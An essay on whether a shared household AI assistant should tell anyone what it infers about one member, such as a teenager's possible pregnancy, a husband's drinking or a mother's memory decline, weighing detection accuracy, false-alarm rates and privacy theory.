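# Confidentiality among household members when a shared AI assistant detects something about one of them

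## A shared assistant, three cases and the people involved

A shared assistant is an AI system that serves several members of one household through common devices, accounts or memory. Amazon's Alexa+, Google's Gemini for Home and Apple's Siri AI all now work this way. Such a system handles the household's shopping, calendars and much of everyone's conversation, so while helping one person it can detect signs of something private about another, such as a pregnancy, heavy drinking or a failing memory. The problem is whom, if anyone, it should tell.

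Suppose a father asks the assistant, through the kitchen speaker, what the family spent on groceries this month and what has changed since the spring. To answer, the assistant checks several months of orders. His 16-year-old daughter adds her own things to the same list. She used to add sanitary pads every month but has added none for two months. In that time she has ordered ginger tea and travel-sickness tablets, though nobody in the family has travelled. She also wears a sleep-tracking ring, which she linked to the assistant herself, and it shows longer nights and more waking. Together, the records suggest that she may be pregnant. Her father asked only about the groceries, and she has not asked the assistant about any of this. The assistant has a second or two to reply, and some of the items that suggest a pregnancy are also correct answers to the father's question.

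### What home assistants do in late 2026

Older home assistants waited for a command. Axios' *AI moves into family life* describes newer ones that can remember conversations and infer a household's patterns. Amazon (2026) says its new Alexa has hundreds of millions of users. Google's Gemini for Home is still in early access, according to Infobae's *Google mejora la velocidad y fluidez de Gemini para el Hogar* (2026), though Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reported some months earlier that it was running in 19 countries.

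Cameras have changed most. According to Google's *Gemini for Home*, a Google camera that used to send an alert such as "person detected" now uses Gemini to write a sentence about what happened, and a feature called Home Brief condenses hours of footage into an evening summary. The summary can name people. *Empowering Service Providers and Hardware Partners with Gemini for Home* (Akella, 2026) gives the example "Julie delivered flowers to Marina upstairs". In June, Apple (2026) announced written descriptions of home camera clips and a search page that puts noteworthy clips at the top. These descriptions can include anything in the camera's view. The journalist who tried a Ring camera for Digital Camera World's *Ring cameras have 30 days free AI commentary* found that it had described her and her husband kissing in bed and had mistaken a pushchair for a tumbler.

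Alexa+ brings together what people say, buy and write. Users can ask it to remember facts about their relatives, send it documents and school emails to question later, and connect their calendars, according to Amazon's list of features. It also has past purchases, viewing and delivery addresses without being asked to remember them, according to Amazon's introduction to the product. Conversations and preferences pass both ways between the home assistant and Amazon's shop, according to the company's description of its shopping assistant. At a conference in December 2025, Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, gave a harmless example of one family member's words reaching another through the assistant (Gerut, 2025, *Amazon’s new Alexa aims to detangle household chaos*). His youngest daughter had suggested some restaurants. When the family later argued about dinner, he asked Alexa which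 ones she had named, and they went out for sushi.

A shared assistant can also learn about household members through sensors. The Echo devices that Amazon launched in 2025 combine camera, microphone, ultrasound and Wi-Fi radar, and can start a routine when they recognise a particular person. Owners may also link the account for an Oura health-tracking ring so that Alexa can suggest a bedtime. Amazon promises that data from Oura's Women's Health feature will not be shared through this link. Without that data, Alexa could still infer a pregnancy from the shopping list.

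The companies' own examples are mostly about parcels, dogs and dinner, and the father in the kitchen did not buy a device to detect pregnancy. But a model can make an inference like the one about his daughter without an extra sensor, by connecting records the household has already given it. Connecting scattered records is an ordinary task for a current language model.

### The roles and the terms

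A finding here is something the assistant infers about a household member without being told it or asked to look for it. Panay's daughter had named her restaurants out loud, so the assistant made no finding when it repeated them. The answer to "What time did the kids get home?", one of Google's own sample questions for its assistant, is not a finding either, because a parent asked for it. The daughter's possible pregnancy is a finding, because nobody told the assistant about it or asked it to look. Home Brief is a borderline case. Somebody in the house turned on the daily summary, which is a general request to look for events, but nobody asked whether Julie had brought Marina flowers. If the same summary mentioned that a husband had opened a second bottle of wine before dinner, and included a conclusion based on that, it would be much closer to a finding than to an answer to a request.

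The detected person is the household member the finding is about. The term still applies if the inference is wrong and she only has a stomach complaint.

The asking member is the person the assistant is serving when the finding arises or becomes relevant. The definition includes "becomes relevant" because an inference may stay in the system's memory for a week before someone's request touches on it. It can be hard to establish who is asking when several people are in the room. Apple's HomeView, a home screen unveiled in October 2026, recognises up to six faces and voices, and when several people want to use it at once, it chooses between them by who last touched it and by other factors, according to KSL's *Apple's HomeView brings personalized Siri to smart home*. It shows personal content only to a recognised member whose own phone or tablet is nearby and recently unlocked, according to FutureFive's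 *Apple launches HomeView smart home screen with Siri AI* (2026).

The account holder is the person who pays for, registers or administers the assistant. In many homes one person does all three, and product design encourages this. Alexa+ users cannot switch between accounts on a device, so Amazon gives families two options on its help page. They can upgrade every adult's account, or they can pick one primary account, register all the devices under it and create a profile there for each member. Amazon recommends picking the account that already has the most devices and routines. A family that follows this advice gives the role to whoever set up the most devices, which is a practical criterion but unrelated to who should learn about a pregnancy.

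*Home Maintainer, Guardian or Companion?* (Martens, Vanden Abeele and De Wolf, 2025), a review of research on AI in the household, reports that the husband or father often manages monitoring technology, and that his idea of appropriate surveillance may differ from everyone else's. But it also reports that in many homes with automated appliances, every member who wanted control had it.

Confidentiality means a duty not to pass on information about a person without their agreement. Whether an assistant owes anyone this duty is an open question that the definition does not settle. Escalation means telling anyone other than the person it concerns what the assistant has detected, whether by mentioning it to the father in the kitchen or by calling an ambulance.

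One person can hold several of these roles. The father is both the asking member and the account holder. If the daughter had asked the speaker why she felt sick every morning, she would have been the asking member as well as the detected person, and most of the difficulty would not have arisen.

### Three cases

The kitchen scene is the pregnancy case, the first of three invented cases. Some of its details stay fixed. The daughter is 16, lives at home and has her own profile on the assistant. Her father registered the account, pays for it and administers it. He asked for a grocery summary and has voiced no suspicion. Nobody else knows whether she has taken a test or whether it has occurred to her that she might be pregnant.

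In the drinking case, a wife is planning the family's week aloud with the assistant, including meals, school events and who takes the car when. Over three months, her husband's orders of spirits have risen from one bottle a fortnight to three a week, and on several evenings he slurred his commands to the assistant. Her plan has him driving their two children, aged seven and ten, home from swimming on Thursday evening. He registered the assistant in his name, she manages its calendars and settings, and they pay for it from a joint bank account, so both fit the definition of account holder.

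The memory case concerns a woman of 74 who shares her house with her adult son. He set up the assistant and pays for it. For some weeks she has been asking it, several times within an hour, what day it is, whether her eye appointment is today and whether her sister has rung. The pattern suggests cognitive decline, but no doctor has examined her memory. She manages her own finances and medicines. One morning her son checks her calendar to see when the eye appointment is.

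Martens and colleagues also consider children, partners and ageing parents when they discuss AI as a "guardian", a system that a family uses to watch over its members. They ask where care turns into control, and the answer depends on the relationship. Many people accept some parental monitoring, and early research suggests that young children often value it. Researchers frequently class surveillance between partners as a form of intimate partner violence. Monitoring older relatives requires balancing their safety against their privacy and independence. A family installs a guardian system to monitor someone, whereas the households in the three cases wanted help with groceries, a weekly plan and a calendar, and the monitoring was a by-product. That monitoring also affects people other than the one who chose the device. "The unit of impact is often the family, not the individual users," Daniel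 Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence told Axios.

### Three possible answers

The assistant can tell the detected person, tell the account holder, or tell no one and finish the task without using the inference. The asking member, perhaps a wife or a father, learns of the finding only if they are also the account holder or if the detected person chooses to tell them.

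Existing products could, at least in principle, tell one household member something without telling the others. Amazon already lets a user leave a reminder for a named relative, which Alexa+ delivers when its camera recognises that person. But a speaker in a shared kitchen is a poor way to bring up a pregnancy, and a phone message would be better.

In the pregnancy case, the daughter is old enough to have a private life, but her father is still legally responsible for her. If the assistant tells her, she may learn something she urgently needs to know. She may equally have known for weeks, and would then learn only that the household's grocery system has detected it too. Her father might be the person best able to help her or the person she most fears, and the assistant can't tell which from a grocery list. Staying silent can also harm her, because her options narrow as the weeks pass. Silence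 is also difficult because her father asked what had changed in the shopping, and a complete answer would mention that the household has stopped buying pads.

Authority does not settle whom the assistant should tell about the drinking. Husband and wife are equals, an adult may lawfully buy whisky, and neither spouse has a general right to reports on the other. The husband knows what he drinks, but he may not know that it has become audible. If told, he may also start paying cash and keeping away from the speaker. In this house, the assistant cannot follow the instruction "Tell the account holder" without first deciding which spouse it means, and the two readings lead to opposite results. The wife's interest goes beyond curiosity, because her children will be in the car on Thursday. Even if the assistant tells no one, it still puts the husband's name down for the drive home.

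The 74-year-old mother might not be able to understand and remember what the assistant tells her. Someone in the early stages of decline may take the news in, see a doctor and put her affairs in order while she can still make the decisions. Someone further along may forget the conversation within hours, and the assistant would then have to choose between keeping quiet and telling her again. Her repeated questions don't show which stage she is in. The son pays the bill, lives in the house and could drive her to an appointment this week. He could also, with the best intentions, begin to take over her money and medicines while she can still manage both. If the assistant tells neither of them, she may lose the months in which she could still have chosen who would help her and with what.

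## How much a detected sign proves

The assistant may be wrong about what it has found. The grocery records in the kitchen show only that pads have dropped off the list. To conclude that the daughter is pregnant, the assistant has to record that signal, attribute it to her and infer a condition that would explain it. An error at any of these three steps can produce a false finding.

### The signal and the person behind it

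Errors in the signal are easiest to see in home cameras. Soon after Google released Home Brief, its evening summary of camera footage, Android Authority's *People think Google Home's latest feature might be in need of an* (2025) collected users' complaints. One user said the summary described somebody walking into the living room, sitting in a recliner and coming back in the evening, when the house had been empty for the whole 24 hours. Other users reported cats listed as raccoons and a passing car's lights described as a person moving about the room. Ars Technica's *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room* describes a system that mistook a dog for a deer. After the reviewer corrected it, the system reported deer less often but did not stop.

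Many people get good results. A journalist for The Verge ran the cameras on her own family for 72 hours and found the descriptions mostly accurate. Some users in Android Authority's report praised their summaries, and one switched off the indoor cameras because a largely accurate account of a day at home with a spouse felt invasive. In 2026 Android Authority was still reporting complaints about misidentified animals. These reports can't establish an error rate, because people are more likely to post about an event that never happened than about a correct summary. But the complaints show that a false event can be described in the same confident, detailed prose as a true one.

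A sign can also be attributed to the wrong person, even when every record is correct. An order history shows which account bought an item, and perhaps which profile, but not who used it. The daughter may have ordered the ginger tea for somebody else, and another family member may now be buying pads for the whole house at the supermarket. The husband may be buying whisky for guests, or for his wife. Retailers have long had this problem. According to VICE, the American chain Target gave each customer a "Guest ID" that linked purchases, credit cards and facts such as marital status. Such a system could mistake a couple who shop with one card for a single customer, and the same can happen with a family on one Alexa account.

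Face and voice recognition solves only part of this problem. It can establish who spoke to the smart speaker or walked past the camera, but not who drank the whisky. It can also name the wrong person, and a Home Brief summary would then attribute a real event to the wrong member of the household.

### Pregnancy from a wearable or a shopping list

Researchers have measured the inference from signal to condition more than any other step. The largest recent study on pregnancy, *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025), comes mainly from Apple. The researchers trained a model on 2.5 billion hours of Apple Watch and iPhone data from about 162,000 adults. The model condenses a week of hourly measurements, including steps, walking speed, resting heart rate and overnight wrist temperature, into a set of numbers from which a simpler model can predict a health condition. They tested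 it on 430 pregnancies in 385 participants, with 24,225 other women under 50 as controls.

The model reached an AUROC of 0.921 when combined with an earlier model of the watch's optical pulse signal. This means that if someone picks one week from a pregnancy and one week from outside any pregnancy at random, the combined model has a 92.1% chance of giving the pregnant week the higher score. Random guessing would get 0.5, and simple averages of the same measurements, together with age, sex and body mass index, got 0.804. AUROC is calculated without setting a threshold for raising an alarm, so 0.921 doesn't mean that the model is right 92% of the time, and it can't be used to work out how many alarms would be false.

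We also can't learn much from the figure about a girl who may be two months pregnant. Erturk and colleagues counted every week from nine months before delivery to one month after it as positive, which mixes the first weeks with the last ones, when a woman's gait and heart rate have changed far more. Every pregnancy in their data ended in a birth, and every participant was at least 18. The daughter's ring supplies sleep data, while the model used 27 measurements. Erturk and colleagues also say they cannot tell how well it would work on data from other makers' devices. More generally, the legal scholar Barbara Evans, in *In the Medical Privacy of One's Own Home*, warns that home health tools trained on volunteers' data may be unreliable for groups that volunteer less.

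The usual evidence for what purchases can reveal is a story about Target. In 2012 Charles Duhigg reported in *The New York Times* that a man near Minneapolis had complained to his local store because it was sending his schoolgirl daughter coupons for cribs and baby clothes. He apologised some days later, because she was pregnant. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) traces the story from a Target statistician's conference talk in 2010, through Duhigg's article, to a *Forbes* headline that Target had worked out the pregnancy before the father did.

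The scoring system is better documented than the anecdote. VICE recounts that the statistician used about 25 products, including unscented lotion and certain vitamins, to give women a pregnancy score. The story of the father rests on an unnamed employee's account. *Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (2020), an essay republished by the AI Incident Database, points out that nothing in the story connects the coupons with the score. A shop that posted maternity coupons at random would also reach some pregnant teenagers whose fathers did not know. One correct guess also does not give an error rate, because the fathers of pregnant girls who got no coupons had no reason to complain. Even this sceptical essay concedes that nobody can know whether the story is true, so a reader's comment under a reprint of Piatetsky's article goes too far in calling it "essentially"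 debunked. If it did happen, the father saw the coupons even though Target had addressed them to his daughter.

So the kitchen inference has no measured accuracy. It may still be good, because a current language model can weigh the pads, the tea, the tablets and the broken nights together, which a score based on 25 products could not do. But a stomach complaint would explain everything except the pads, and those have several ordinary explanations.

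### Intoxication from a voice

The husband's slurred commands look like stronger evidence, and one laboratory result seems to support that, although the experiment did not test natural speech in a natural setting. In the 2023 experiment at Stanford and the University of Toronto, a model detected intoxication with 97.5% accuracy, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Detection of Alcohol Intoxication Using Voice Features*. The 18 adult participants (Medical Xpress, 2023) drank a dose of alcohol matched to their weight and read tongue twisters aloud for up to seven hours. A smartphone recorded them from one or two feet away, and the model compared each recording with the same person's sober voice.

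A newer experiment is closer to the husband's situation in the kitchen, and its results are much less encouraging. In *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside*, Greer, Fleig and colleagues (2026) also recorded 18 people, before drinking and again with breath alcohol at or above 0.08%, the American limit for driving. The phrases included commands to an imaginary car assistant, such as a request for the weather. For each test, the researchers trained the model on 17 people and tested it on the one left out. The best version was right 61% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.65. Some speakers sounded clearly different after drinking and others hardly changed. Subtracting a person's sober baseline made little difference, so years of exposure to the husband's voice might not help the assistant much.

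Some of the gap between such results can come from how researchers divide their recordings. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) examined this in models that detect depression. Accuracy was close to 98% when the same speakers appeared in both training and test recordings, but fell sharply on new speakers. One of the most accurate models could also identify the speaker 91% of the time, so it may have been recognising individual voices rather than signs of depression. A household assistant hears the same few voices every day, but to use that advantage it would need recordings of the husband labelled drunk and sober, and it has no breathalyser results to base those labels on.

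A slurred command can have causes other than drinking. *Survey on biomarkers in human vocalizations* (2024) reports that sleepiness is detectable in a single sustained vowel, and the husband gives these commands in the evening, when he may be tired. The survey also gives 73% as the winning result in a 2011 contest to detect intoxication from a single utterance. Greer and colleagues report that breath alcohol is an imperfect guide to impairment, since some people are visibly impaired below the limit and others show little impairment above it. Even if a detector correctly identified drunken speech on Monday, that would not show that he has a drinking problem or that he will be unfit to drive on Thursday. The sixfold rise in his orders of spirits is probably the better evidence in this house, though it is also the evidence most easily attributed to the wrong person.

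### Cognitive impairment from speech and movement

There is more research on failing memory, most of it on mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline in memory or thinking that often comes before dementia. *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment* (Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood, 2025) reviewed 54 studies and pooled the accuracy figures from those that reported them. Speech analysis detected 80% of the people with impairment and correctly cleared 77% of those without it. Many of the studies were small, and participants were typically given set tasks, such as describing a picture or retelling a story, which an assistant rarely hears.

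Models can also detect cognitive impairment from free conversation. Kiyoshige, Ogata and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and testing AI-based voice biomarker models to detect cognitive impairment*, recorded 1,461 older Japanese adults talking for three minutes, trained models on two-thirds of them and tested on the rest. The best model detected 85% of the impaired people and correctly classified 76% of the others as unimpaired, with an AUROC of 0.89. Some of that performance came from age and sex, which alone reached 0.80. The test group also combined visitors to day-care centres, of whom 81% were impaired, with people reached by a telephone survey, of whom 21% were. Within either group the AUROC was only about 0.80, so the model may have succeeded partly by telling the two groups apart.

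The study closest to the case of the 74-year-old mother is *Cog-TiPRO* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which collected real Alexa commands from 15 older adults at home over 18 months, at about 47 commands per person per week. Eight of the 15 scored as impaired on a standard test. The best combination of models classified people correctly 73.8% of the time. Answering "impaired" for everybody would have been right 53% of the time, and several of the models did no better than that. The study used small language models from 2025 and earlier, and a current assistant might well do better with the same commands. However, with 15 people, classifying one more or one fewer correctly changes the result by almost seven percentage points.

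Single signs are weaker still. In *Speech rate as a biomarker of cognitive impairment in technology‐directed tasks*, Cohn, Weakley and Lanzi (2025) analysed Alexa commands read aloud by 89 older adults and found that those with lower cognitive scores spoke more slowly. But the healthy, mildly impaired and demented groups overlapped, and Cohn and colleagues call slow speech a "nonspecific" marker. Behaviour at home gives similar hints. The review *Clinical Outcomes of Passive Sensors in Remote Monitoring* reports that people with mild impairment used the bathroom and kitchen more than others in one study, and had more broken sleep and missed medicines in another. *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Early Cognitive Decline* describes a cohort study, *Sensors in-Home for Elder Wellbeing*, that puts sensors on medicine boxes, beds, keys and wallets and checks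 participants against a clinical review every year. The assistant in the mother's house has no yearly review to check its guesses against.

Asking the same question several times within an hour, as she did, is stronger evidence than slow speech, but none of these studies measured how strong. She may not be hearing the answers, or she may be worried about the appointment. The appointment is for her eyes, so she may also keep asking the speaker what day it is because she can no longer read the clock or calendar.

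### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector better than most of these would often be wrong, because the conditions are uncommon among the people it watches. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. The prior is the probability that a person has the condition before the test. The probability that a positive result is correct depends on all three:

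probability correct = (sensitivity × prior) / (sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior))

If 1% of 10,000 people have a condition, a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity will detect 90 of the 100 who have it and wrongly flag 5% of the 9,900 who do not, or 495 people. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, about 15%. If 10% of the people have the condition, the test gives 900 correct alarms and 450 false ones, so 67% are correct.

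The table applies the formula to some other tests. The row for Kiyoshige and colleagues uses their measured sensitivity and specificity. In their test group, 72% of positive results were correct, but 42% of that group were impaired.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Alarms correct at a 1% prior | Alarms correct at a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 85% and 76% (Kiyoshige and colleagues) | 3% | 28% |
| 90% and 95% | 15% | 67% |
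| 90% and 99% | 48% | 91% |
| 90% and 99.9% | 90% | 99% |

A doctor usually tests someone who has come in with a complaint, which raises the prior. An assistant that checks everybody doesn't have that advantage. If the test in the worked example were run once on 100 million people at a 1% prior, it would produce 900,000 correct findings and almost five million false ones. The assistant also repeats the check every day. If the errors were independent from day to day, a healthy person would have about a four in five chance of at least one false alarm within a month. In practice the errors would often repeat. A man who mumbles when he is tired would set off the same false alarm every evening, and the repetition would look like confirmation.

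More sensors produce more false alarms unless the designers set a stricter threshold for each. The psychiatrists Kim, Hsu and colleagues note in *Incidental Findings in Deep Phenotyping Research* that, in studies that follow participants through their phones and wearables, unsought findings multiply with every added stream of data. The certainty of these findings is also hard to judge, because it depends on an algorithm whose accuracy the study is still testing and may differ from one person to the next.

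However, an assistant rarely relies on just one sign. Two independent signs, each as good as the test in the worked example, would raise a 1% prior to about 77%. But the signs in the kitchen are not independent. One bout of stomach trouble could cause the tea, the tablets and the bad nights, so counting them as three separate pieces of evidence would make the assistant far too confident.

### What low confidence changes

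The harm done by a finding that is probably false depends heavily on who receives it. Suppose twenty households each have a daughter like the one in the pregnancy case, and the assistant suspects all twenty are pregnant but is right about three. If it writes privately to the daughters, the other seventeen get an odd and perhaps embarrassing message. Most will know immediately that it is wrong, and any who are unsure can take a home test. If it tells the fathers, seventeen of them will have a false suspicion that they cannot check without questioning their daughters or going through their daughters' things. Some fathers will do this, and apologizing afterwards will not undo the harm.

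The husband can also check the finding, since he knows what he drank. He may deny a true finding, which is a real weakness of asking him, but that does not make a false one more harmful. His wife could check only by watching or confronting him, and she might rearrange the children's week because he sounded tired.

The argument is weakest for the mother. She can't tell by introspection whether her memory is failing, and a doctor's assessment takes time and may frighten her. Her son might be the better judge, because he sees her every day and may know that she is waiting for new glasses. But he might also start handling her bank account before anyone has examined her. The assistant can limit the damage by telling her what it observed without offering a diagnosis. For example, it can tell her that she asked about the appointment four times before lunch, which is true whatever the reason, and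 she can explain why.

Low confidence therefore favours an inform-first rule, under which the assistant tells the detected person before anyone else and, without a special reason, tells no one else. This holds only if the assistant has identified the right person. If the missing pads and the ginger tea belong to the daughter's older sister, a private message to the daughter reveals her sister's possible pregnancy. The assistant can message the daughter while unsure whether she is pregnant, because she can find out, but it needs to be much surer that the signs are hers.

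## Whether there is a confidence to keep when nobody confided

Telling the daughter first limits the harm if the assistant is wrong. But suppose it is right and she is pregnant. Her father could still object that the assistant has no business keeping this from him. She never told it anything in confidence, and it worked out the pregnancy largely from groceries he paid for. His argument has four premises:

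1. A duty of confidentiality arises only when one person entrusts information to another.
2. The daughter entrusted nothing about a pregnancy to the assistant.
3. The assistant obtained its records legitimately, and drawing a conclusion from such records wrongs nobody.
4. If drawing the conclusion wrongs nobody, passing it on wrongs nobody either.

If all four are true, the assistant has no duty to the daughter to stay silent. The same would hold for the husband's slurred commands and the mother's repeated questions.

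### Testing the premises

People often owe each other discretion about things that nobody entrusted to them. In *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, Rumbold and Wilson (2018) describe neighbours who quarrel so loudly that you can't help hearing. You know they don't mean to broadcast it, so you should try not to follow the details. If a salacious email reaches you by mistake, you shouldn't read it, let alone forward it. They argue that people give up a right to privacy only intentionally. A neighbour who can't avoid overhearing a careless couple can still keep quiet afterwards. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, whom they are answering, thought that a passer-by who stops to listen to a shouting couple violates no right and at worst behaves badly. Even on her view, a company choosing a default for millions of homes has a reason to avoid bad behaviour.

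The daughter told the assistant nothing about a pregnancy, but she entrusted it with her sleep data when she linked her ring. Rumbold and Wilson give the example of a man who leaves his neighbour a key so that she can water the garden. The key also gives access to the swimming pool, but he has not given her permission to swim. Likewise, the daughter's permission to use her sleep data for one purpose does not cover every other use. The ginger tea is different, because she put it on a list that her father can read.

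*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz 2022) gives the best defence of the third premise. Its "Inference Principle" is that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In Mainz's example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realising that this reveals his kidney failure. Tom infers this and seems to have done nothing wrong, even if Smith would rather he didn't know. Mainz argues, by analogy with Robert Nozick's theory of just property, that a series of unobjectionable steps cannot have an objectionable result.

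Rumbold and Wilson think that inferring a fact someone wants to hide can infringe her right to privacy, even if she shared the evidence herself. They imagine an actress, Annabel, who posts her DNA online to promote medical research. A geneticist discovers from it that she has a rare disorder, which she wanted to hide, and tells the newspapers. They think he violates her right to privacy, and that even a party guest who deduced the disorder from her stories would infringe it. Mainz replies that this asks too much, because someone who knows that a certain pickup truck predicts voting Republican would have to avoid finding out what his neighbour drives.

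Mainz seems to be right about the inference itself, since the assistant can hardly compare several months of orders without detecting that the pads are missing. But his principle protects people who reason from information they already hold legitimately. The father could draw his own conclusion from the shared list, but he has never had his daughter's sleep data. Mainz also says that anyone who waives the right to privacy over some information waives it over whatever one can infer from it, because information is "closed under entailment". But missing pads only make a pregnancy more likely and don't entail it. He also allows that Tom might have obtained the facts by deception if he had asked for them knowing what they would reveal and that Smith didn't realize this. A company comes close to this if it invites a teenager to link a ring for bedtime advice, knowing that her sleep data may also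 reveal a pregnancy.

The father's argument is weakest where it moves from inferring to telling, because an assistant doesn't have to announce what it can't avoid inferring. The geneticist could have worked out Annabel's disorder and kept it to himself. Smith told Tom about the dialysis but did not tell Tom's colleagues.

However, the duty that remains is weaker than a promise of secrecy. Rumbold and Wilson think it can be right to infringe someone's privacy. If you work out over a family meal that your sister has lost her job, you may be justified in telling the rest of the family so that they can support her. The duty also covers only what you have reason to think the person wants to keep private, so the geneticist could have published Annabel's eye colour. A 16-year-old clearly may want to keep her pregnancy private. It is less clear that the mother may want to keep her questions about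 her appointment private, since she asks them aloud in a house she shares with her son.

### Secrecy, privacy and the housekeeper

The father might also say that his daughter wasn't keeping a secret, which may be true but doesn't help his case. In *Bok*, a set of course notes, Lee quotes Sissela Bok, the philosopher who wrote *Secrets*, who defines keeping a secret from someone as intentionally blocking information from reaching that person. Bok defines privacy as protection from unwanted access by others, including access to personal information. A girl who hasn't realised that she is pregnant can't be hiding it, and a husband who orders whisky through a shared assistant isn't hiding much, but both still have privacy to lose.

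Confidentiality, by contrast, is a duty of whoever has the information, and it can protect people who are hiding nothing. If it covered only secrets, it would protect a girl who paid cash for a pregnancy test to hide it, but not a girl who didn't know she might be pregnant, even though the second girl is less prepared for her father's questions.

If the assistant deliberately says nothing to the father, it is keeping a secret from him. Bok presumes that lying is wrong unless it is justified, but she makes no such presumption about secrecy. On her view, the assistant would need a justification for lying to him about the shopping, but would not always need one for saying nothing.

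Suppose the family has a housekeeper instead of an assistant. She notices the same signs while doing the shopping and emptying the bathroom bin, but the daughter has confided nothing. If the housekeeper told the neighbours, most people would say she had wronged the girl. They would disagree more about whether she may tell the father, who employs her and is responsible for his daughter. Many would expect her to speak to the girl first and go to him only if the girl seemed to be in danger. A lodger who heard the girl being sick every morning would have no duty to report it to the father, but he too should not tell the neighbours. Living or working close to people therefore seems to create some duty of discretion. The housekeeper's job also gives her a loyalty to the father, which can conflict with that duty.

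Lawyers and therapists who serve several members of one family have professional rules for such conflicts, but housekeepers and lodgers mostly have to rely on ordinary decency. So did Joe Cornacchia, a delicatessen owner in Jane Jacobs's book on American cities whom Rumbold and Wilson discuss. He usually held a dozen of his neighbours' keys, and they trusted him because he wished them well and thought it was none of his business whom they let into their homes.

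An assistant mostly needs to be more discreet than a housekeeper. It can compare months of orders with a sleep record, while she sees only what is in front of her. The family can see when she is in the room, but may not notice when the assistant is listening. She also forgets things, and a participant in a recent study of home robots said that a friend might forget what they overheard but the robot would not. But a housekeeper who has worked in the house for ten years may know whether the father would help or shout, so she may judge better when to break her silence. An assistant that has listened to the family for years might learn this too.

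### What confidentiality would protect

In another extract in Lee's *Bok*, Bok defends people's control over their secrets by appealing to their identity, plans, actions and property. A pregnancy affects at least the first three. If the father learns of it first, his daughter can no longer decide whom to tell, when and in what words. He may question her before she knows whether she is pregnant. The mother has a similar interest in deciding who learns about her memory. But nobody can fully control what others notice. Rumbold and Wilson adopt the philosopher Andrei Marmor's view that people have a right only to a "reasonable measure of control" over how they present themselves. The husband can't complain if his wife smells whisky on his breath.

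Confidentiality also protects the trust people need to live near an assistant. For *It's like a pet. . . but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people from 15 American households to design privacy features for a shared home robot. Participants worried that one member might gain access to another's private conversations with the robot. About half the households discussed how it should deliver private messages, and some suggested that it announce only that it had a message, or send the message to the person's phone. Many said they had no particular secrets from each other but still wanted this separation. The sample was small and well educated, and one test scenario involved information that was not very sensitive, a reminder about balloons for a surprise party.

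Fear of being overheard may also change what people say. For *Smart homes, private homes?* (2017), Birchley, Huxtable and colleagues interviewed 20 smart-home researchers. One thought that people with a recording device at home would keep asking themselves whether to speak. If the daughter learned that the assistant had told her father, she might never ask it where to find a clinic. But her father might stop trusting an assistant that had kept her pregnancy from him. Trust is therefore the strongest reason for confidentiality when everyone knows the rule beforehand.

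The third ground is that the assistant created the information. Before it connected the records, nobody in the house knew about the pregnancy, except perhaps the daughter, so its silence takes nothing from the father that he already had. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, argues that the rules for simple data, such as purchases, do not automatically extend to what someone can infer from them. Customers may accept that a shop has their purchase history and still be shocked that it knows they are pregnant. She compares this to a fertiliser bomb, which nobody is entitled to make just because the ingredients are harmless. The rules for information about pregnancy also do not automatically apply to every purchase that might hint at it, such as ginger tea. Each transfer of information needs its own assessment, so the father may still be entitled to know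 his grocery total.

### Contextual integrity and three recipients

Nissenbaum makes such an assessment using contextual integrity, a theory she had already set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). On this theory, people can share information without losing privacy as long as they follow the legitimate norms of the setting it came from. Finding the relevant norm requires specifying five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it is shared, such as in confidence or with the consent of the person it is about. Changing a single parameter can turn a proper transfer into a violation. For example, a patient's symptoms may be shared with a doctor but not with the patient's employer.

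In the pregnancy case, the daughter is the subject, the assistant is the sender, and the type of information is a possible pregnancy inferred from shopping and sleep. The recipient and the terms can vary. Besides the daughter and her father, the table includes the assistant maker's online shop as a recipient, because some assistants already exchange preferences with such a shop.

| Recipient | Terms | Nearest familiar norm | Fit with the norm |
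|---|---|---|---|
| The daughter | Privately, before anyone else | People may know facts about their own health | Good, although she may not expect them from a shopping assistant |
| Her father | Without her agreement, when he asks about groceries | Parents look after their children's health, but teenagers keep some things to themselves | Disputed |
| The company's shop | Automatically, to choose which products to show | Shops know what customers buy, not whether they are pregnant | Poor |

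The shop is the worst recipient, and telling it might also inform the father, who could see cots and baby clothes among the suggestions on the family's account. Whether the father himself should be told is harder to assess. Nissenbaum points out that a norm can require a parent's consent rather than the subject's, so her theory doesn't rule out that he could authorise the assistant to tell him. That leaves open whether he has that authority over a 16-year-old.

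A practice that breaks a familiar norm may still be better than the one it replaces. Nissenbaum would ask who gains and loses, what happens to values such as autonomy, and whether sharing the information serves the purposes of the setting. Here it is unclear whether the daughter would gain or lose, because her father might help her or frighten her. A family's purposes include both looking after children and letting them grow up. Telling her first lets her ask for his help herself, but risks losing time if she does nothing.

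### When the norms are unsettled

The theory works best where people already agree on the norms. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis cites critics who argue that conscientious people could apply it to the same facts and reach different conclusions. He explains that people applying the theory to a new technology first look for a similar older setting, as scholars did when they compared search engines with public libraries, and then judge any departure from that setting's norms. The choice of comparison nearly decides the answer for a shared assistant, because a housekeeper should be discreet while a baby monitor is meant to report to the parents.

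Marriage raises the same problem in the drinking case. Diamantis describes it as a setting that often has strong norms of openness between spouses and confidentiality towards outsiders. It is unclear whether the openness he describes favours telling the wife about the whisky, because it is reciprocal, and a norm that spouses tell each other things may not allow a machine to report on one of them.

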